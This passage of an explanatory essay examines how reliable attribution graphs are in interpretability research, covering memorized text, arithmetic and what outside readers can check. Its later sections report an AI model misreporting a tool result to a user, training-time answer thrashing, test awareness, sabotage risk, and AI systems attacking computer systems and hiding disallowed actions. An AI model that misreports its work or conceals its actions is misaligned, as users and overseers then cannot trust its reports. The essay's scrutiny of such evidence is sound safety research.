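The results so far mostly compare different models. A more direct test of the method keeps the model and prompt the same and changes only the transcoder. The researchers who built the XOR network ran this test on Gemma 2 (2B), which has memorized the MIT licence, a standard software licence. They studied how the model predicts "sell" in the licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell".

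In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce "sell". One group promotes any form of the word, including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another verb in the same form. Features for software licences and for the phrase "and/or" also contribute, as do some direct connections from words specific to this licence. The researchers conclude that Gemma's general grammar keeps working and that memorization adds a small correction.

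The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell", but that feature's inputs come mostly from features in the first two layers, which either stand for individual tokens or are active regardless of the text. The graph has no equivalent of the verb-list features. Anyone who saw only this graph would conclude that Gemma had memorized the passage.

To check that the verb-list features were real, the researchers wrote 20 texts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the texts with lists and in none of the others. Suppressing them on the licence made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". Suppressing them on an invented licence produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

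These tests show that the features affect Gemma's choice of verb form, an effect missing from the CLT graph. They don't fully establish how the features became active, and the graphs differ on this earlier part of the computation. Gemma could have recognised the licence from memory and then activated the same features, and suppressing them would still have changed "sell" to "selling".

The researchers acknowledge that either graph could be right. Gemma may use something like a lookup table for memorized text, in which case the intermediate steps in the PLT graph are artifacts. But Georg Lange, one of the researchers, has mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorized sequences. If that is a general problem, CLTs may perform especially poorly on this prompt.

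They also checked whether the two transcoders differ on other text. For each graph, they measured how much of the support for the top answer comes from features up to layer $n$:

$$F(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{N}\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, $w_e$ is an edge's weight, and $N$ is the last layer. If every layer contributed equally, the curve would rise in a straight line.

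The PLT curve is close to a straight line, while the CLT curve jumps almost to its maximum by layer 1. The researchers describe a set of 60 prompts, split equally among memorized passages, prompts they wrote and sentences from the internet. The published curves cover 45 prompts. The difference is therefore not limited to one licence, but it doesn't show which transcoder is right.

The choice of transcoder can change the main conclusion. Two graphs of the same output could support opposite conclusions about whether a model is reasoning or reciting. The researchers say that results that looked solid with PLTs often failed to reappear with CLTs.

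### "Greater than" in GPT-2

When two transcoders disagree, comparing their graphs with an older explanation can help. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out part of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The war can't end before it starts, so the model should choose a number above 11. The researchers found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, and this cut-off moves with the starting year.

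Goodfire used its CLT to make a graph of the 1711 prompt. The researchers selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt, one for each starting year, and measured which answers each feature promoted.

Few of the many relevant features worked like the neurons. The strongest input to the answer "18" was a feature that mainly promotes numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is exactly 11.

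Several features had no obvious connection to the task. One promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active in phrases such as "pros and cons". It ranked sixth among the inputs to the answer "20". Another promotes small numbers, which seems to work against the right answer.

A reader of the CLT graph might conclude that GPT-2 combines many special cases and rough tendencies, while the neuron study suggests a more general comparison. The two accounts could partly describe the same computation, because many narrow features can together do what a few broad neurons do.

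The selection method probably makes the difference look larger than it is. Goodfire chose its features on a single prompt, so a feature that responds only to 11 was as likely to be chosen as one that responds to every year. The 2023 study chose its neurons using many prompts, which favours general ones. Goodfire acknowledges that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

There was also an unexplained conflict in the evidence for individual features. In the experiment, the feature that promotes numbers above 60 seemed to ignore the starting year, but in ordinary text it was most active just before the largest year in a sequence. Those excerpts would support labeling it a comparison feature, while the experiment suggests something cruder. Goodfire doesn't report changing any of the features in GPT-2 to see which description predicts the effect better.

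### Addition: lookup tables or a helix

A graph can be useful on one addition prompt and still give a poor picture of the model's general method for adding. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) presented evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix. Seen from one end, a helix is a circle, so we can picture part of this representation as a clock with ten positions. A number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/10$, so numbers with the same last digit share a position.

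To add two numbers, the model can then add their angles, using rules such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

On a circle with ten positions, 36 sits six-tenths of the way round and 59 sits nine-tenths, because their last digits are 6 and 9. Adding these gives one full turn plus five-tenths, so 36 + 59 ends in 5. Circles of other sizes can supply the rest of the answer.

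Attribution graphs of addition show features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, rather than a circle. It would take 55 such features to cover every pair of last digits, even if order doesn't matter, while the clock algorithm covers them all with one rule.

Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoders may have "shattered" the circle into separate features. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information with few active features, but not for preserving the geometric arrangement of the numbers. A transcoder can therefore do well by using a separate feature for each combination. These features give the right result on any one sum, but a reader who sees only that sum's graph has no reason to suspect a circle.

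The models may also actually use many special cases. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a long-standing question about whether language models calculate with general algorithms or heuristics, and earlier studies support both answers. We therefore can't assume that the helix is the true mechanism and the lookup table is an error introduced by the transcoder.

Research on neurons suggests that the two descriptions may be more similar than they appear. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 (8B) to 28 neurons, 0.2% of one layer. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers set all the layer's other neurons to zero and dropped sharply when they set these 28 to zero. The 28 neurons form groups that repeat at different intervals, much like circles of different sizes.

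Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the activity of the matching transcoder features for every pair of numbers and saw similar repeating patterns. A reader who looked at a single sum would see only that a feature is active, and could easily mistake it for one entry in a table.

In Llama, at least, transcoders can preserve some of the periodic structure, even though the single-prompt graph doesn't show it. This may not be true of the features in Anthropic's graphs, which come from other models and a different type of transcoder. Testing a feature on many sums would help show whether it has this structure.

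### Retraining the same transcoder

Shabalin and Piotrowski's retraining experiment on Gemma 3 (4B) covered five sizes of transcoder. For each size, they counted how many features had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start:

| Features in each transcoder | Features with a match | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
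| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of features that both versions found. At most sizes, more than half of the matching features were close copies of single neurons. Training larger transcoders therefore doesn't make the features more repeatable.

Results are somewhat more consistent if we compare groups of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features that rarely reappear between training runs still lie in low-dimensional spaces that do reappear. Two runs may divide the same space into different features. The clock for addition would be easy to divide differently, since no position on a circle is an obvious place to start.

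If transcoders behave similarly, two graphs could differ in their individual features but match in what a group of those features does. Researchers could test this by building the same graph with several separately trained transcoders and comparing the supernodes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs made from transcoders with graphs made from neurons and found that many nodes in one type have a counterpart in the other, with similar connections and effects on the output. In one exception, Gemma 3 (4B) translates the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into features that respond more specifically to red, which makes the graph easier to read.

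### The joint verdict and what has changed since

In their joint post of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues, from five organisations, wrote that the replications had "reproduced many of the findings" of the original work. They reported that the graphs generally made sense and revealed both expected and unexpected mechanisms, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable.

They also described serious limits. Small models tend to have less interesting mechanisms than Haiku, each graph covers only one prompt, and error nodes often block the path a researcher wants to follow.

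The verdict came from people who had built or adopted the method, including its inventors. The post also doesn't say how many attempts failed. Visitors to Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs by then, but the post discusses only a few examples, so we can't work out a success rate. *DifFRACT* discloses more about its selection. Its researchers built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded.

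Some of the gaps have since narrowed. *circuit-tracer* now works with more transcoders and larger models, and Lin and colleagues have shown the Dallas graph for Qwen 3 (1.7B) with attention included. Some studies, such as Hanna and Ameisen's, test hundreds of prompts and report where the expected mechanism is missing.

Other results from 2026 are less favourable. In the joint post, CLTs generally scored better than PLTs, but the licence example shows that the two can support opposite explanations. The retraining results raise doubts about individual PLT features, and error nodes remain a problem on the larger open models.

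Research on open models has contributed least on the behaviours that matter most for safety. Anthropic's study of Haiku included refusals, jailbreaks and written reasoning that didn't match how the model reached its answer. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied these behaviours systematically with circuits. Work published since then has begun to study jailbreaks and faulty reasoning steps.

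Hanna and Ameisen left out mismatched reasoning because Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters do poorly on such complex tasks. They also note that circuit studies of open models with more than 8 billion parameters are still rare, partly because few large models have public transcoders.

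## What a reader can verify from a published graph alone

Most of the tests described so far require the model itself. People who read a company's safety document usually have only a diagram, or at best an interactive page, and have to decide whether to believe the explanation that comes with it. To get from "the graph shows mechanism M" to "the model behaves this way because of M", they need six premises:

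1. Someone computed the graph correctly, from the stated model and prompt.
2. The error nodes don't hold the step that decided the answer.
3. Pruning removed no rival path.
4. Nothing decisive happened in the attention patterns or in features that stayed off.
5. The substitute network works by the same mechanism as the model.
6. The prompt is representative of the behaviour in the claim.

If one of these fails, the explanation could still be true, but the graph no longer supports it.

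A reader with only the graph file can inspect only what the publisher put in it. With the transcoder's weights, a reader can also examine features and connections that the file leaves out. A reader who can also run the model and change its activations can test the graph's predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, outsiders have only the graph files.

| Premise | Graph file | Transcoder weights as well | Interventions on the model as well |
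|---|---|---|---|
| Correct computation | Whether the graph obeys its own rules | Part of each edge between features at the same token position | Everything, by rebuilding the graph |
| Errors | Which steps the surviving error nodes feed into | Little more | Whether an error changes the answer |
| Pruning | The net input missing from each feature, or every deleted path if the file is unpruned | Parts of some deleted edges | Every deleted path |
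| Attention and silent features | Almost nothing | A long list of silent features to suspect | Why heads attended where they did, and what a second prompt switches on |
| Shared mechanism | Nothing directly | Features that might skip steps | Whether changes have the predicted effects |
| Representative prompt | Whether the claim goes beyond the prompt | Little more | Whether similar prompts give similar graphs |

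### What the published files contain

The interactive pages Anthropic published in March 2025 contain pruned graphs, so they omit the deleted nodes and edges. They include the remaining error nodes but show each only as a point with outgoing edges, without the vector it represents.

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for a few individual prompts, but not for their simplified diagrams. Offering the unpruned graph as a download alongside the readable page would largely settle the premise about pruning. Nobody could read the whole graph, but a reader could search the file for a rival path.

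If a pruned file gives a feature's activation, a reader can calculate how much net input to that feature is missing. In a full graph, the edges into an active feature add up to its activation, so the missing input is the activation minus the sum of the remaining edges. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and remaining edges of 2, 0.9 and −0.5. These edges add up to 2.4, so pruning removed a net input of 0.6. A small difference is only weak evidence that pruning removed little, because large deleted edges with opposite signs can cancel.

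Some diagrams can't be right, whatever the model does. Suppose a diagram shows the two numbers in an addition feeding straight into a feature for "the sum is 5", which is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, a single step can't produce such a feature. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold, so if $h(x, y)$ is its pre-activation for $x + y$, then

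$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. (This assumes that attention works the same way on all four sums.) If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A reader who sees such a diagram knows that a step is missing or a label is wrong.

Labels are worth checking separately because they determine what mechanism the graph seems to show. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the easiest features to label are those that respond to particular words, which are common in early layers, and those that promote particular words, which are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researchers sometimes also look at the features connected to them when choosing labels.

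The reasoning is slightly circular when a feature's label is based partly on its connections. If a researcher labels a feature "harmful request" partly because it connects to refusal features, the connection will look sensible to readers even if the label is wrong. The text excerpts are a more independent check on the label.

### Checking the edges

A reader can confirm from the graph file alone that edges run forward through the layers, that none leads back to an earlier token, and that none enters an error node. If the model is still available, the reader can also send it the prompt and see whether its answer matches the one in the graph. A badly computed graph could pass all of these checks.

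The transcoder's weights allow a partial recalculation. The part of an edge that goes straight up the residual stream, without passing through an attention head, equals the source feature's activation times the virtual weight between the two features. For a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues define that weight as

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

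Here $W_{dec}^{s,\ell}$ is what the source feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc}^{t}$ is the direction the target $t$ responds to. The sum covers the layers from the source up to the target, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how closely the two vectors align. A reader can calculate all of this without the model.

Suppose the source has an activation of 4 and the virtual weight is 0.4, so the direct part of the edge is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. If the graph gives the edge as 2, attention heads must have carried the remaining 0.4. The reader would need the model's attention weights and the attention patterns on this prompt to check that amount.

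When two features are at different token positions, the whole edge between them passes through attention, so readers can't confirm any of it from the transcoder's weights. Many of the most interesting edges are like this, including the one from "Digital" to "say D_" in the acronym graph. If a company released its transcoder but kept the model private, outsiders couldn't check these edges.

A reader can also use the weights to look for silent features, by adding up each inactive feature's direct inputs from active features at the same position and listing the inactive features with the most negative totals. But the list would contain many false leads, because many large virtual weights have no effect in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of an 18L feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest were to features with no clear relation to games.

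### What only the model can settle

A reader with the model can test an error node by replacing the MLP output at that point with the transcoder's reconstruction. If the answer changes, the error mattered, but the test doesn't show what the missing computation was.

Attention is harder to judge from outside, and a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how much can depend on it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in the study, each with two options. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

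The researchers traced the drop to attention scores. Features that detect harm interacted with refusal features and lowered the scores for the correct option, so the relevant heads no longer attended to it. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

An attribution graph with frozen attention would have no edge for this effect, so a reader might conclude that Haiku didn't know the answer. The recovery to 93% suggests Haiku still had the information for most of the questions.

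Readers who can't run interventions can at least look at the ones the publisher reports, especially those that test what should stay the same as well as what should change. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", 18L's graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. If the paths are separate, suppressing one should make "basketball" less likely without weakening the other much. Ameisen and colleagues found this for both paths.

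Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 was tested on rough size as well as on last digits. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the features for the rough size of the sum but did not affect the path for the last digit. A graph that had mixed up the two paths would probably have failed this test. Readers still have to trust the publisher to report failed tests as well as successful ones.

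### From one prompt to a behaviour

A graph traces one answer to one prompt, while safety claims usually concern behaviour across many prompts. The researchers also chose the published graphs of Haiku from the roughly one in four prompts that gave them satisfying insight. They wrote that even in these cases, their discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

That success rate doesn't measure how often the graphs were right, but it matters to readers of a safety document. Suppose a team makes graphs for 20 cases of a worrying behaviour, learns something from five and publishes the clearest one. The other 15 cases might involve the same mechanism, obscured by error nodes, or a different one. A reader can't begin to assess this without knowing how many cases the team tried.

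Researchers can support a broader claim by testing features on more inputs. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues plotted how each feature on the equals sign responds to every two-digit addition. The plots describe each feature completely within that set, so a label such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" doesn't depend on a single sum. Researchers can't list every case of refusal or deception this way, but they can assemble a set of related prompts, as they did with the 129 questions.

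### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, includes attribution graphs among the methods in its alignment assessment.

Anthropic built these graphs with weakly causal crosscoders rather than the cross-layer transcoders of 2025. Crosscoders are related to sparse autoencoders but have features that span several layers. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier work on attention for the method. The card's description of its recurring methods doesn't give the crosscoders' number of features, reconstruction error or scores, so readers can't estimate how much of the computation these graphs leave unexplained.

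One graph concerns a pattern that Anthropic found in an automated audit. When a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In the published example, the correct answer to a maths problem is 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model said it had returned 491. Investigators initially found features related to bugs and deception, so they considered whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

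The graph pointed to a more innocent explanation. Two mechanisms pushed the model toward different answers. One attended to the tool's result, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. The other attended to the user's message, where the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. The earlier calculation had the stronger influence, and Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from it "rather than any intentional deception".

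Anthropic published a schematic of the two mechanisms and examples of the deception features. Its account of the case includes no interactive graph, scores or interventions, so a reader can't check any of the six premises directly.

If the graph is accurate, it is reasonable evidence of where the number 491 came from, but it supports only that part of the conclusion. A model that was deliberately misleading the user would probably also take 491 from its own earlier calculation. To tell whether the model was doing this, we would need to know why it relied more on that calculation than on the tool's result. Anthropic's account doesn't explain this, and the multiple-choice study shows that, at least in Haiku, a refusal feature can change an answer by redirecting attention.

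The card's other evidence is more relevant to intent. Features for deception were active on tokens after the model wrote 491. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. For the token after 491, the oracle produced "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response". When the investigators had the model write the user's next message, its replies included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

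Anthropic infers that the model inserted the number because of its earlier calculation and only then recognised the report as misleading. This inference is plausible, but would be more convincing if the card stated whether any deception features were active before the model wrote the number.

The explanation may also cover only some cases of the behaviour. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem in advance, but not the contents of a file it hasn't opened. If Opus 4.6 also misreports surprising results that it couldn't have worked out, the expected value must come from somewhere else. A graph of one maths problem can't show whether Opus 4.6 misreports such results.

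### The answer that kept coming out as 48

Another graph in the card concerns "answer thrashing", Anthropic's name for episodes in training when Opus 4.6 went back and forth between two answers and seemed distressed. In one transcript, the model repeatedly worked out the correct area of a triangle, 24 cm², but kept writing 48 and finally answered 48, which the training process had mistakenly rewarded.

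Anthropic traced the final answer back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, and took this as evidence that the model had memorized the wrong answer. The card describes the graph in one sentence and includes no diagram.

A reader can check even less of this graph than of the one for 491. The explanation is still easier to believe, because most of the evidence for it comes from outside the graph. Anthropic knows that the training label was wrong, and it often saw the same behaviour on other problems with wrong labels. The activation oracle also produced "the standard answer is 48" for a token in the problem statement.

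The graph also shows that the wrong answer was present before the model began its written working. But the feature could come from a quick miscalculation rather than memorization, since 48 is twice 24. Someone could test this by changing the numbers in the problem. If the model tends to double the answer by mistake, it should do so with the new numbers too. If it memorized 48, it should either keep writing 48 or stop making the error.

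### How much of the safety case depends on graphs

Anthropic's overall argument that Opus 4.6 is safe depends little on either graph. The company's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which sets out part of that argument, assesses the risk that the model, acting on its own, will undermine an organisation's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rates this risk as "very low but not negligible".

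One main claim is that the alignment assessment found no evidence that the model consistently pursues dangerous goals. Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence for this claim, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing. Anthropic says the claim isn't enough unless its training methods are also unlikely to produce such goals and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them. If both graphs were wrong, Anthropic would lose its explanation of two odd behaviours but keep most of its evidence for the claim.

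The public version of the risk report omits some passages. Anthropic planned to show these to some external reviewers, who would also comment on whether the omissions were appropriate. It could do the same with attribution graphs. Reviewers could get the unpruned files, request interventions, and state publicly which premises they could check.

A later document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, also has about 30 pages on model internals, with sections on destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing and awareness of being tested. Anthropic released this more capable model only to selected partners in April. None of the section headings mentions attribution graphs, but neither do those in the Opus 4.6 card, so we can't tell from the headings whether the investigators used any.

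### Graphs as a source of tests

An incomplete graph can still help a reviewer decide what to test. If a company reports only that its model "got confused" by a tool, a reviewer has little to follow up. The graph for 491 identifies two competing sources for the answer, and a reviewer can design an experiment for each. A reviewer with access to the model could stop it from attending to the earlier calculation and see whether it then reports 492. If Anthropic's explanation is right, suppressing any deception features that were active before the number should make no difference.

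Anyone who can use Opus 4.6 could also run a simpler test, in which the tool returns a random number or the text of a file the model hasn't seen. The model can't have worked out these results beforehand, so if Anthropic's explanation is right, it should report them correctly. If it still replaces surprising results with more ordinary ones, the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

When a reviewer uses a graph this way, the graph's accuracy matters less because the evidence comes from the follow-up test. This is a good reason to publish graphs even when their scores are mediocre.

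A graph only suggests tests of what it contains. A reviewer looking at the graph for 491 would have no reason to ask about an inactive feature or a pruned path. Reviewers with little time may also skip the tests and accept the explanation because the diagram is detailed and makes sense. For them, a partial graph could be worse than none, because without one they would still see the behaviour as unexplained.

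### The move towards other tools

Some researchers doubt that tracing mechanisms in this much detail is the best use of their time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now tries to solve safety problems directly and measures its progress with experiments.

Neel Nanda, who presented the change in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The auditors were studying whether the model recognised when it was being tested. Nanda argued that they made progress with a simple difference between activations, without needing anything close to a full understanding of the model.

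The Opus 4.6 system card reports that early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic investigated with an activation oracle and a feature for Russia. Both pointed to Russian by the word "next", before the message contained any direct sign that the user spoke Russian.

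The investigators then applied the oracle to every token in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the model represented the new language well before writing in it. This test needed no graph and covered more than one case, but it doesn't prove that the early guess caused the switch. To test that, the investigators would have had to change the guess and see whether the model still switched.

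Descriptions in words can also be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method in the audit of Opus 4.6. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so the researchers check their case studies with independent methods.

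Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Attribution graphs came out of this programme. As of 3 December 2026, the team gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

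Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already uses these translations in monitoring systems, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

Lindsey's reasons for the change suggest that outsiders will increasingly need explanations of model behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about its reasoning from what it writes. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey sees a growing need to find the causes of such incidents and explain them clearly to the public.

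Explanations that consist mainly of activations translated into text will be easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but harder for an outsider to check, because a sentence about what a model was "thinking" has no edges to add up and no error nodes to mark where the translation failed.
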